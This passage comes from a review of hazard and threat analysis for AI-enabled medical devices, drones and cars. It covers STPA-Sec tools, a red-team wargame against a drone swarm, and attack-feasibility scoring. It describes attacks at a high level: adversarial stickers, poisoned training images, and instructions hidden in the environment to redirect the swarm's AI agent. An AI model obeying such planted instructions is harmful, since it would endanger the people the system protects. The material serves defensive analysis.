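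Mitra and colleagues' main example is d-Nav, an app that recommends insulin doses. A meter sends the patient's glucose readings through a cloud server to a trained component, which calculates a dose. The app displays the dose, and the patient or a caregiver sets the insulin pump. They chose dangerously low blood sugar as the hazard and "injecting excess insulin" as the unsafe command. In their scenario, an attacker gets into the patient's Wi-Fi network through an unpatched router and alters the readings on their way to the server. The component then recommends too much insulin, although nobody has tampered with the component, the app or the pump.

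Ordinary faults affect the same feedback path. Mitra and colleagues report a recall of 126,271 units of another glucose-monitoring system because its app could log the same reading twice. They also found more than 1,460 adverse-event reports from 2015 to 2024 for devices with machine learning. About 61% of the reported problems involved poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or false negative results. These cases provide some evidence for the accidental column of an STPA-Sec table, although the trained component wasn't necessarily at fault.

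The tool at the centre of this work began as SAM, which Hallajiyan, Dharmalingam and colleagues presented at a workshop in October 2024. They studied 20 devices and drew a general control structure with six elements: the patient, a sensor, an actuator, a medical practitioner, an interface such as a phone, and the trained controller. An analyst adds or removes elements to match a particular device. SAM then searches a public database of known software vulnerabilities for weaknesses in the connected equipment and uses a language model to write an attack scenario for each one.

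SAM automates only part of STPA-Sec, because the analyst has to supply the hazards and unsafe commands. Its searches were also broad, returning 593 vulnerability records for d-Nav's Wi-Fi connection alone. The researchers checked the scenarios that three language models generated for two devices and judged between 84% and 96% of the steps correct.

Somebody has to check the generated scenarios. One of them included a "model inversion attack" that would make the dosing component predict a wrong dose. The sentence reads well and fits the scenario, but model inversion normally means using a model's outputs to infer private information, such as details about a patient.

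### SAMD and its evaluation

The newer version, described in *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), first extracts the names of communication protocols, operating systems and other technologies from a device's documents. It then retrieves up to ten of the most recent vulnerability records for each technology and uses a language model to assess whether an attacker could use each vulnerability to feed false data to the trained component. Another prompt then produces a five-stage attack scenario, from reconnaissance to the effect on the patient.

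Hallajiyan and colleagues applied it to five devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration:

| Device | Function | Records the tool selected | Confirmed by hand | Scenarios judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | 9 | 4 | 100% |
| ABMD | Measures bone density in CT scans | 8 | 6 | 100% |
| IDx-DR v2.3 | Detects diabetic eye disease in retinal images | 22 | 17 | 76.5% |
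| KIDScore D3 | Assesses developing embryos | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing from video | 17 | 8 | 100% |

The tool retrieved 165 records and selected 57, of which the researchers confirmed 36 (63.2%). An analyst would therefore discard about one selected record in three, which is reasonable given that they would not have to read all 165. Fourteen of the confirmed vulnerabilities had no patch yet.

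The evidence that the tool misses few relevant records is weaker. The researchers checked 22 of the 108 records it had rejected and found none that were relevant. They call this 100% recall in the sample, but a sample of that size could contain no relevant records even if about a dozen of the 108 were relevant.

The tool can also miss a vulnerability before the filtering step, because it retrieves only the ten most recent records. Almost all the confirmed vulnerabilities dated from 2025, but medical equipment often stays in use for many years. Mitra and colleagues had listed a retinal camera sold with a Windows 7 computer as a possible way into IDx-DR, and the tool's search could easily miss an old Windows 7 vulnerability.

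The tool found all 30 technologies named in the documents, but manufacturers keep many details confidential. None of the documents for the five devices named the firmware, for example. A manufacturer using the tool on its own designs should get a more complete result.

The overall accuracy reported for the scenarios is 95.3%. This is the average of the five percentages in the table, so the single scenario for KIDScore counts as much as the 17 for IDx-DR. Counting every scenario equally gives about 32 correct out of 36, or 89%. Two other language models checked whether each step was consistent with the device description and the vulnerability record, and both had to accept every step. This rule is strict, but both models could make the same mistake. The score also doesn't measure whether the attacks would work on the devices.

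SAMD's longest run, for IDx-DR, took just over three minutes. Hallajiyan and colleagues estimate that the same analysis would take five and a half hours by hand. They still recommend a final human review. The tool covers false data during use but not poisoned training data, so an analyst would also need something like DeepSTPA's development loops.

The analyst must also include the medical practitioner as a controller for every device except d-Nav, the only one that works without a practitioner's direct involvement. A false result from the other devices harms the patient only if a practitioner acts on it, and whether they would question it depends on what other information they have. A practitioner who also examines the patient has some independent feedback, unlike one who receives only the device's report.

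### A wargame with a drone swarm

The work described so far has relied on defenders imagining what an attacker might do. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tested a defence against an opposing team. The system in their exercise was a swarm of drones guarding the perimeter of a military base. One person supervises the swarm through an AI agent, which sends missions to the drones and raises alerts. A trained vision model reports what the drones' sensors detect.

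The defenders used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose mitigations, and the attackers used a modified form of it. The attackers started with the losses and hazards they wanted to cause. Because they didn't know how the defenders had built the system, they worked out what any such system would have to do: plan a mission, turn the plan into actions, avoid obstacles, keep each drone stable on its route and recognise things worth reporting. All five functions existed in the defenders' design. The attackers then looked for unsafe commands and preferred attacks that would work on many possible designs.

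Both teams listed the same four losses, but the defenders ranked loss of life first and loss of sensitive information last, while the attackers ranked loss of sensitive information first and loss of life third. The teams also identified mostly the same hazards, although only the attackers identified the hazard of a drone becoming uncontrollable.

The attackers proposed 21 attacks. Of these, 20 were relevant to the system, 11 were attacks the defenders had not anticipated, and 10 at least partly succeeded. Draining a drone's battery, jamming its radio and overwhelming the human supervisor with alerts were among the many that didn't depend on fooling the vision model. Others were specific to AI, such as hiding instructions for the agent in the physical surroundings or using false alarms to corrupt its memory.

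The result is encouraging for attackers who use the method, because they identified the main functions of a system without seeing its design. STPA-Sec helped defenders anticipate 10 of the attacks, but a team that relied on its own analysis would have missed just over half of this list.

That fraction comes from one pair of teams and one system, so it isn't a general detection rate for STPA-Sec. The outcomes are judgements made in an exercise, not results of trials with drones. A more experienced pair of teams could have produced quite different numbers. The exercise also didn't include attackers or defenders using another method, so we can't tell from it whether STPA-Sec caused either side's successes. Because both teams used versions of the same method, they may have overlooked the same attacks, which would then be missing from the 21.

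Walsh and colleagues describe three attacks aimed at the same unsafe command, in which a drone doesn't issue an alert when an unidentified person is present:

| Attack | Defence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders disguise themselves as friendly forces | Printed tags that identify friendly forces | Attack fails |
| Intruders wear adversarial patches | Adversarial training and input processing, both under consideration | Practical testing required |
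| Intruders create ambiguous signals that draw the drone off its route | None | Attack succeeds |

The verdict on the disguise seems a little generous, since someone who got hold of a printed tag might copy it. Leaving the patch undecided was sensible, because STPA-Sec can show that a patch would matter if it worked, but an experiment is needed to find out whether it hides a person from this camera at the relevant distance.

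The third attack doesn't require any error by the vision model, because the drone is designed to investigate ambiguous signals. A second drone could cover the route the first one abandons, but the attackers also listed an attack that triggers investigations by two drones at once.

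## Rating attacks that have no failure rate

The defenders in the drone exercise faced 20 relevant attacks, and few projects have the resources to treat every attack on such a list as equally urgent. Engineers normally rank accidental causes by how much harm each could do and how often it occurs. Nobody knows how often someone will alter a stop sign, so carmakers instead rate how easy the attack would be.

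### HARA and TARA side by side

In HARA, engineers grade severity from S0 to S3, exposure from E0 to E4 and controllability from C0 to C3, with higher numbers meaning greater danger. The three grades determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. The highest grade on all three scales gives D, and each step down on any one scale lowers the level by one letter.

TARA uses two scales, as Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*. The analyst rates impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe, separately for safety, finances, operation and privacy. Attack feasibility is very low, low, medium or high. A matrix then turns the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. This is the example matrix from ISO/SAE 21434:

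| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The standard illustrates the method with a car's headlamps. An attacker breaks into the navigation computer over Bluetooth and sends a false command that turns off the headlamps at night, and the car hits a tree. The impact is severe and the feasibility is medium, so the risk value is 4.

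HARA and TARA share only the scale for injuries. TARA's criteria for safety impact follow the severity classes of ISO 26262, so a fatal collision gets the same rating whether dirt or a sticker caused it. HARA also rates exposure and controllability, while TARA rates how easily someone could cause the hazard.

### Exposure when the attacker chooses the place

Exposure is the share of time a car spends in a situation where a malfunction would be dangerous. Suppose a missed stop sign is most likely to kill someone at a junction just beyond the crest of a hill, and the car spends 0.5% of its driving time approaching such junctions. The exposure grade in HARA would be E2, which lowers the integrity level from D to B. This makes sense if a dirty lens causes the car to miss the sign, because dirt is no more likely to collect near a crest than anywhere else.

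An attacker who wants a collision will put the sticker on the sign beyond the crest, so the analyst can't use the 0.5% figure to estimate how often the attack and the dangerous junction coincide. Similarly, the operational profile no longer describes the inputs once somebody chooses them. The analyst could grade exposure E4 for every attack, but then exposure wouldn't help to rank attacks.

Exposure still matters when the attacker can't create the situation. If a backdoor works only in snow, the attacker has to wait for snow. *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0* (Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson, 2021), which updates a risk model that several vehicle companies use, accounts for this by rating how long the attacker can reach the target. Its "exposure time" scale runs from rare to unlimited, and "unlimited" includes any moment that the attacker can trigger. In HARA, "exposure" therefore refers to the car's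 time in a situation, while in HEAVENS 2.0 it refers to the attacker's opportunity.

### Scoring the attacker's effort

ISO/SAE 21434 recommends several ways to rate feasibility. The most detailed is the attack-potential approach, in which the analyst assigns points for five things the attacker needs and adds them up. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, give these values:

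| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 week 0; 1 month 1; 6 months 4; 3 years 10; 10 years 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity (access) | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

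A total of 0 to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Elapsed time includes the time to find the vulnerability and to carry out the attack, according to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023). The points for elapsed time may come from a draft of the standard, so a team should check them against the edition it uses.

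Here are two ways to alter the stop sign and two ways to poison the training images. The assumptions are illustrative:

| Factor | Sticker from a downloaded pattern | Sticker designed for this car | Upload to an open dataset | Bribe to a labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 week: 0 | 6 months: 4 | 1 month: 1 | 6 months: 4 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
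| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 | Confidential: 7 |
| Window | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Unlimited: 0 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 1 | 18 | 4 | 18 |
| Feasibility | High | Medium | High | Medium |

The downloaded pattern scores 1 point because the attacker needs only a printer and a few minutes at the sign. But that score applies only if the sticker works, and most published attacks tested on production cars failed. If the published patterns don't work on this car, the analyst should rate an attacker who develops a new pattern. That attacker buys the car's camera unit, sets up a test bench, and spends months developing the pattern, using some information that the carmaker shares only with its suppliers.

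The rating for a poisoned dataset depends most on how the attacker can get access to it. Anyone can upload to an open collection, but an outsider who wants to corrupt a private dataset has to find out who labels the images and how the firm checks them, and then reach a labeller while the work is going on.

### How one assumption changes the class

The custom sticker's 18 points are near the top of the range for medium feasibility. Raising any one of the five factors by a single step brings the total to between 20 and 24, which makes the feasibility low. If the team decides that the attacker would need the network's trained parameters, which the carmaker keeps strictly confidential, the total becomes 26 and the feasibility very low. If somebody then posts a working pattern online, the total falls to 1 and the feasibility becomes high. With a severe impact and no change to the car, the risk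 value has gone from 4 to 2 to 5.

The rating for the private dataset depends on who the attacker is. A dishonest labeller already knows the procedures and handles the images every day. If the team scores knowledge and window of opportunity at 0 for this person, the total drops from 18 to 7, which makes the feasibility high.

An attacker may plant a backdoor by poisoning the data years before the car is on the road. The team then has to decide whether to count the wait as elapsed time, even though waiting takes no effort. If the team counts it and rates the elapsed time at three years, the outsider's total rises from 18 to 24, which is in the low feasibility class. The team should record whether it counted the wait, because two teams that agree about everything else could still choose different classes.

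The five factors also don't cover money, the attacker's motive or the share of attempts that succeed. A bribe of €500 therefore scores the same as one of €50,000. The impact rating doesn't distinguish a sticker, which endangers people at one junction, from a poisoned classifier, which could endanger people wherever that model of car is sold, because both already have the highest safety impact.

Lautenbach and colleagues recommend giving a threat scenario the rating of its easiest attack path, a rule they attribute to the standard. If the scenario is "someone tampers with the sign so that cars don't stop", its feasibility is high because putting a bag over the sign is easy. Even a classifier that resisted every sticker attack would not change that rating, so the analyst has to rate stickers as a separate scenario to see what the classifier contributes.

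### Different methods, different ratings

The choice of method can matter as much as the assumptions. HEAVENS 2.0 leaves out elapsed time, scores each of the other four factors from 0 (hardest for the attacker) to 3 (easiest), and divides the total by the maximum of 12. If the team treats the sign as something near the car that the attacker can use at any time, the custom sticker gets 1 for expertise and 2 each for knowledge, window and equipment, for a result of 7/12, or 0.58. Medium feasibility starts at 0.60, so the attack is rated low under HEAVENS 2.0 but medium under the attack-potential method.

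HEAVENS 2.0 also has a stricter risk matrix, which gives a severe attack with low feasibility a risk value of 4. The standard's example matrix gives a 4 to a severe attack with medium feasibility, so the two methods happen to reach the same value. A team that combined the feasibility rating from one method with the matrix from the other would get either 3 or 5.

For a first pass, Lautenbach and colleagues suggest giving attacks that need physical access a low rating and remote attacks a high one. This shortcut is meant for attacks on a vehicle's electronics. It doesn't suit an attack on a road sign, because the attacker has to stand at the junction but never has to touch a car.

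Röttgermann and colleagues compared the attack-potential method with the original HEAVENS model for all 256 combinations of the four shared factors. The two methods gave the same class for 189 combinations and differed by one class for the other 67. This is fairly good agreement, but the researchers calculated the elapsed time from the other factors instead of setting it independently. They also compared the methods only with each other, so the result doesn't show that either one ranks real attacks correctly.

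Impact ratings can also change with the method. Marques and colleagues rated the headlamp attack again using CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns, and got a risk value of 3 instead of 4. They attribute the difference to how they calculated feasibility, but their matrix would still have given 4 with the highest impact rating. The risk value fell because the typical severity listed in CAPEC for this Bluetooth attack is one step below the highest. That severity applies to the attack pattern in general and does not account for the danger of a car losing its headlamps at night.

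### A joint HARA and TARA for perception

Pavlitska and colleagues combined HARA and TARA in one workflow for a camera-based perception module. They assumed a car that can drive itself in at least some conditions. Both analyses start from the same description of the module, but each has its own scenarios and ratings. HARA produces safety goals, and TARA produces a decision on how to treat each risk.

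They applied the workflow to five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation, inefficiency, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. These are the entries for lack of robustness:

| Analysis | Scenario | Controllability or feasibility | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARA | A crafted input causes a crash or a missed detection | C3: no driver to fall back on | Safety goal: robustness against manipulation |
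| TARA | An attacker places a crafted object in the scene | Medium: physical access | High risk |
| TARA | An attacker uploads manipulated training images | High: easy injection | High risk |
| TARA | A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium: physical proximity | High risk |

The shared description helps the safety and security teams see that the same weakness concerns both of them. But the HARA row covers only crafted inputs, so the safety team has to rate exposure, the rating that makes least sense for an attack. The row also omits accidental disturbances such as blur and sensor noise, for which an exposure rating would work well.

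The workflow may explain why "easy injection" doesn't distinguish an open dataset from a private one, as noted earlier. Pavlitska and colleagues identified the model-update and training pipeline as an asset, but set it aside because they thought the networks' limitations didn't directly affect it. They instead put the poisoning scenario under the network's behaviour and rated it without setting out an attack path.

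The doubtful rating may not have changed Pavlitska and colleagues' conclusion. In the same table, a sticker attack with high impact and medium feasibility also counts as a high risk, so lowering the poisoning scenario's feasibility to medium would probably have made no difference, though lowering it to low might have. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement and aren't based on incident data or a panel of experts.

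### Evidence for "easy"

A carmaker could test how easily images get into its dataset by submitting 50 harmless marked images by the route an attacker would use and counting how many reach the training set. If all 50 get through, the carmaker can be 95% confident that the checks let at least 94% of such images pass, and "easy injection" would be a fair description of that route. If the checks stop 45 of the 50, an attacker would need to submit about ten times as many images as the attack requires, which might attract attention.

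This trial measures access but not effect, so the carmaker also needs training experiments to find out how many poisoned images would produce the behaviour in its own network. If the attack needs a few hundred images and the route allows ten a month, the elapsed time is measured in years.

Some factors, such as expertise, will still require judgement. Lautenbach and colleagues report that practitioners who used the original HEAVENS model discussed at length what the ratings meant, and that different groups interpreted them differently. The window of opportunity was one of the most troublesome factors. Several people should therefore score the attack separately before they discuss it, and the worksheet should show the range of their totals. A range of 15 to 18 supports a medium rating, but if the totals run from 8 to 26, the team doesn't yet know what attack it is rating.

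### Can an attack have a probability?

According to *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry from the software vendor itemis, security ratings don't use probabilities because attackers look for the least effort and don't act at random. Attackers also adapt to defences, their past behaviour doesn't limit what they do next, and publishing one technique can change every estimate. An analyst therefore can't assign a probability to an attack the way a reliability engineer can to a camera failure.

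One reply to the premise about adaptation is to measure how often attempted attacks succeed. This avoids predicting attempts, but the attacker still chooses which attack to use. Suppose three stickers work on 5%, 20% and 60% of approaches. An attacker who has tested all three will use the one that works on 60%, so the average of 28% is irrelevant. Someone may also invent a fourth that works better. The highest measured success rate is therefore a rough minimum for what a capable attacker could achieve, but a safety engineer usually wants a maximum.

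An analyst can combine such conditional rates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. Qi and colleagues sketch one for HILLS that lets the analyst set the probability of some threats to 100%. This is a reasonable way to examine what would happen if the attack took place, as long as nobody mistakes the result for an ordinary failure probability.

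For example, if the car's map lacks 1% of stop signs and an attacker's stickers work 90% of the time, the car would miss the stop on 0.9% of approaches to altered signs. That is 900 times the earlier figure of 1 in 100,000 approaches for two independent accidents, but it applies only to altered signs. Attacks would therefore cause more missed stops than these accidents if more than one approach in 900 was to an altered sign. If the attacker could see the map and altered only signs missing from it, the threshold would be one in 90,000.

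An engineer may not know the share of altered signs but may have good reasons to think it is far below the threshold, which is easier to defend than a precise guess. The calculation still needs realistic success rates, but Qi and colleagues provide only illustrative probabilities. They describe the use of such networks with HILLS as an open challenge.

A model of the attacker's costs accounts for adaptation more directly. Suppose an attack has a 60% chance of success, and success is worth €10,000 to the attacker. A purely financial attacker would try it if it cost less than €6,000. Developing a sticker for €50,000 wouldn't be worthwhile, but printing a published one for €20 would. The model therefore predicts a sudden jump in attacks after publication instead of a steady rate. It works best for fraud and theft, where the gain is money. It is much less useful for predicting attacks by people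 who want to hurt a particular person or are just curious about what the car will do.

The premise about past behaviour is too strong as a general claim. Burglars choose their targets and adapt to locks, but insurers can use past claims to set premiums because many people commit burglaries and their methods change slowly. Attacks on trained components in cars have no comparable record.

Li and colleagues' copula model multiplies the rate of attempted attacks by the chance that each one succeeds. They based the rate on a 72-hour contest in which 48 hacking teams attacked 16 driver-assistance systems. The teams had made 161,559 attempts after 56 hours, but none succeeded in the time allowed, so Li and colleagues assumed an initial success probability of 3 in 100,000.

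Even that small number looks high for their data. It implies about five successes in 161,559 attempts, and if the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%. In one set of simulations, the model gives a 44% probability of a successful attack within 200 hours. That probability would fall to about 6% with an initial success probability ten times smaller, and rise to more than 99% with one ten times larger.

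Li and colleagues also assumed how attacks and hardware faults are related, because they had no data on both occurring in the same component. In one setting, the probability of both within 200 hours is about 8 in 10,000 if they are independent, 18 in 10,000 with strong positive dependence, and 4 in a million with strong negative dependence.

Such a model can still help compare designs if one performs better under every plausible assumption. In one simulation by Li and colleagues, releasing a software patch after 24 hours instead of 48 roughly halved the probability of joint failure. But part of that reduction follows from the model's assumption that attacks fade quickly once the patch is out.

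Publishing an attack can change ratings as quickly as the premise implies, but for fewer cars. When a sticker attack is published, the rating can change overnight for every car it works on. Other cars needn't be affected, as the failed attacks on production cars showed. An accident investigation can have a similar effect, since discovering a design fault also changes the estimate for a whole fleet at once.

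The argument rules out treating past attacks as a stable failure rate, but an analyst can still give a probability as a judgement, such as "between 1% and 20% that someone will alter a sign on this route next year". A range that wide may be too vague to set a budget, but it shows how little the analyst knows. Both a probability and a feasibility class need a date and a list of events that would require a new rating, such as the publication of a working attack. ISO/SAE (2021) state in the introduction to their standard that engineering should keep up with "evolving attack methods".

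### Valid and invalid comparisons

A team can compare the feasibility of two attack paths if it rated both at about the same time, using the same point table and consistent assumptions about the attacker. It can also compare one path before and after a defence is added. For example, if tighter controls at the labelling firm change the outsider's window of opportunity from moderate to difficult, the total rises from 18 to 24 and the feasibility falls from medium to low.

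The totals only rank attacks by difficulty, so an attack with 18 points is harder than one with 9 but not necessarily twice as hard. For the same reason, the team can't multiply the classes of two steps to rate an attack that needs both. It can compare a "medium" from the attack-potential method with a "medium" from HEAVENS 2.0 only after checking how the two scales correspond.

The integrity level in HARA determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test a function, while the risk value in TARA helps them decide what to do about a threat. A risk value of 4 therefore isn't equivalent to any integrity level. The safety impact in TARA is comparable to the severity in HARA, because both describe the injury.

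Comparing an attack's feasibility with a failure rate is a mistake. "Very low" feasibility means that an attacker would need a great deal of time, skill, information, access or equipment, but a group that already has these could attack whenever it chose. The rating therefore doesn't mean that an attack is rarer than the hardware failures covered by ISO 26262, which sets a target for a function at level D of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours.

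## Joint or separate analysis, and what standards require

A carmaker can't add a feasibility class for an attack to a failure rate, so it needs separate ratings for attacks and accidents. It could still search for the causes of both in one analysis. In *A Novel System-Theoretic Matrix-Based Approach to Analysing Safety and Security*, Liew, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2021) sort existing methods into safety analyses that use information about attacks, security analyses that use information about failures, and combined analyses in which the two share their results. They tried their own method, a combined analysis based on STPA, on a commercial cloud service that monitors and controls home batteries.

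### The case for one analysis

The argument for a joint analysis has three premises: accidents and attacks lead to the same losses, they arise from the same design flaws, and the same fixes often work for both. If all three are true, separate teams will duplicate much of their work and may make two fixes where one would be enough.

The premise about losses is true of injuries and damage. Both teams in the drone wargame, for example, listed the same losses. The premise is less true of attacks on information. Someone who copies a carmaker's trained classifier costs the company money but doesn't make the car any more likely to run a stop sign. (If the thief then uses the copy to design a sticker, the theft becomes a step in an attack that the safety team should know about.)

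The premise about design flaws is also mostly right, since a classifier that can't read defaced signs will fail whether a vandal or an attacker painted them. But the real stop sign beside a fast road can create a hazard even when the classifier, the planner and the brakes have no flaws.

Some fixes work for both accidental and malicious causes, but others work for only one. A map from an independent source can make up for a dirty lens, a forgotten sign design or a sticker. A second camera of the same type protects against a broken camera but not against a sticker, because both cameras will see it. The premise holds often but not always, so someone has to check each fix against both kinds of cause.

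Some researchers go further and leave causes out of the analysis. Liew and colleagues describe SAFE, a method by Procter and colleagues that sorts the bad inputs a component might receive into seven categories. The analyst works out what each category would do to the component, regardless of whether a fault or an attacker produced the input. A planner that receives "speed limit" instead of "stop sign" will make the same mistake in either case.

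Liew and colleagues accept that the effects are the same but argue that analysts need to know the cause to choose a sensible fix. Suppose an old component might receive corrupted messages through a cable. If nobody could realistically reach the cable to inject false messages, making the cable more reliable may be cheaper than redesigning the component to filter out corrupted messages. Their objection seems right, because analysts can find a hazard from the effect alone but need the cause to judge whether a fix will work and is worth the money.

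### Objections and replies

A safety team can reasonably stop when the remaining causes are rare enough, but an attacker can search for those causes and needs only one. This is a good reason to use different stopping rules for accidents and attacks. The teams can still search together, because the security team should next review the rare accidental causes that the safety team accepted.

Another objection is that threats change faster than designs. A car sold this year may still be on the road in 15 years, while a new attack can appear online tomorrow. Czekster (2025), in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues*, warns that a threat model may be obsolete by the time someone finishes updating it. A team that had to reopen the whole hazard analysis after every new paper would soon stop doing so.

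The team can avoid this by separating the parts of the analysis that change slowly from those that change quickly. A hazard such as "the car enters the junction without stopping" stays the same when the design or the known attacks change. The unsafe commands change only when the design does. The attack scenarios and their ratings can go in a dated appendix that refers to those commands, so that a newly published sticker attack changes a few rows rather than the whole document.

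The two teams also know different things. Safety engineers know how long the car takes to stop and how drivers react when it fails to. Security engineers know how someone might reach a labelling contractor or an update server. One mixed team could do both jobs badly. Pereira and colleagues, whose work Liew and colleagues review, had a safety team use STPA and a security team use a US government risk-assessment guide. The security team joined the safety team for some steps, and the two teams then checked both sets of requirements together for conflicts. This arrangement keeps the specialists but also makes them read each other's work.

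Secrecy is a less obvious difficulty. Czekster notes that organisations rarely share their threat models, mainly because they fear helping attackers or competitors. Safety analyses, however, normally pass between suppliers, carmakers and assessors. A joint document that explains exactly which sign the classifier misreads would be useful to all of them, but anyone who stole it could use it to plan an attack. The dated appendix reduces this risk too, because the carmaker can restrict who sees it.

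### A safe stop that an attacker can trigger

The most serious objection to joint analysis is that safety and security measures can conflict. An automated car might be designed to stop in its lane whenever it can no longer rely on its camera. This is one form of what ISO (2022) calls a fallback, in which a driver or the automation responds to a failure or a detected insufficiency by either continuing to drive or bringing the car to a "minimal risk condition". ISO's examples of situations that call for a response include a sensor blocked by ice.

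Suppose that, across a fleet, a car's cameras become unreliable by accident 1,000 times a year. If the cars kept driving, 20 would crash. If they stopped, one would be hit from behind. The rule to stop therefore reduces crashes by 19 a year, and the safety team would be right to want it.

Now suppose someone at the roadside can make the car's self-check report a camera fault when the camera is working well enough to drive. Without the rule, the car would have continued unharmed. With it, the car stops wherever the attacker chooses, such as just beyond a blind bend, where one stopped car in five gets hit. It would take 19 ÷ 0.2 = 95 such stops a year to cancel out the whole benefit of the rule. (All these figures are illustrative.)

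If 500 cars with this rule passed the bend every day, the attacker could cause 95 stops in under five hours. In practice the police would probably close the road after the first collision, so 95 stops would require attacks in several places. But the attacker may want only one collision at a chosen bend, regardless of the annual total.

A security team working alone might propose deleting the rule, and the safety team would refuse. A team that looked at both columns could instead have the car slow gradually, turn on its hazard lights and use its remaining sensors to reach the shoulder. This takes longer, so two of the 1,000 accidental cases would end in a crash instead of one, but at the blind bend only one car in 100 would be hit. The rule would then prevent 18 crashes a year, and the attacker would have to cause 1,800 stops to cancel that benefit.

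The new rule also creates problems, because the car has to drive for a few more seconds with a camera that may be unreliable. If the camera fault is real and the other sensors are poor, stopping in the lane may still be better. The engineers could base the choice on the type of road and how much the other sensors can detect.

Updates cause a different conflict. After someone publishes a working sticker, the security team wants to send out a retrained classifier quickly. Retraining can change how the classifier reads every sign, including those it used to read correctly, so the safety team wants to repeat its tests first. Longer testing lowers the chance of introducing a new fault but leaves the cars vulnerable to the sticker for longer. A carmaker can decide in advance which tests it will never skip and which restrictions it can impose until the update is ready, such as making drivers confirm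 stops at certain junctions.

Liew and colleagues distinguish conflicts like these from reinforcement, in which a safety requirement and a security requirement support each other, and from conditional dependency, in which one relies on the other. The independent map of stop signs is an example of reinforcement. The safe stop also depends on security, because it works only if the brakes accept commands from the planner and from no other source.

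They found little published work on how to identify conflicts, but they cite a consensus that engineers should find them early, because resolving them late costs more. The objection is therefore a reason to work together, since separate teams create the same conflicts but each may see only its own side of a conflict until the design is nearly finished.

The evidence for joint analysis is still mostly reasoning and single case studies. Nobody has shown that joint teams build safer cars than separate teams of the same size. The best arrangement seems to be for accident specialists and attack specialists to share one list of hazards and one diagram of the control loops, keep separate ratings, and review every proposed fix together.

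### Which document covers an altered road sign?

Carmakers that analyze safety and security separately have to make sure that one of the analyses covers adversarial stickers on stop signs. It isn't obvious which one should, because an attacker can place a sticker without breaking into a computer or touching the car.

ISO 26262 doesn't cover a misreading caused by an adversarial input. It deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, including random hardware failures and systematic faults. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), engineers who use ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is safe and look for departures from it. When a camera takes a sharp picture of a stickered sign and a correctly installed classifier misreads it, there may be no such departure.

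ISO 21448, published in 2022, was meant to fill that gap. It covers functional insufficiencies and specifically mentions poor robustness to variations in sensor input as a cause of hazardous behaviour. The standard may not explicitly mention deep neural networks, as Pavlitska and colleagues write, but ISO says in the introduction that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning, and lists the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms among the topics covered.

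A sign that vandals have painted over clearly falls within the scope of ISO 21448, which includes the effects of weather, other road users and "passive infrastructure". It is less clear whether the standard covers a sign that someone altered to deceive cars. ISO's scope statement excludes cybersecurity threats and feature abuse, which it defines as deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. ISO assigns attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to the security standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

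But ISO also includes reasonably foreseeable misuse by "other road participants". A teenager who puts a sticker on a sign to see how cars react might count as one. ISO excludes intentional alterations to the system's operation from foreseeable misuse, but the sign isn't part of the car. Two safety teams could therefore cite the same standard, one to include the sticker in its analysis and the other to leave it out.

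ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), covers the security of electrical and electronic systems in series-production vehicles, including their components and interfaces. An altered road sign can fall within the standard even though the sign is neither a component nor an interface, because the camera that looks at it is a component and the standard defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a weakness in the classifier. Pavlitska and colleagues read the standard this way, since they used its TARA process to rate both stickers and poisoned images. They also mention earlier work by Ghosh and colleagues that applied TARA to attacks on traffic signs. A security team that thinks only of networks, keys and software could easily miss the altered sign.

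*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, December 2024) covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in vehicles' AI elements, and includes a safety analysis of the dataset. This makes it the most useful of the ISO documents for controlling mislabelled images. But it extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and leaves hazard and risk analysis to those two standards and others. Its table of related publications doesn't list ISO/SAE 21434.

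Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, a manufacturer builds an argument, supported by evidence, that its product is safe. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, the standard names adversarial vulnerabilities as a problem with neural networks and requires rigorous justification for safety claims. It is meant for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so the maker of a driver-assistance system would have less reason to use it.

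| Document | What it covers | Sign hidden by graffiti | Sign altered to deceive cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Malfunctions from hardware failures and systematic faults | No | No |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Functional insufficiencies | Yes | The classifier's weakness, but probably not the attack |
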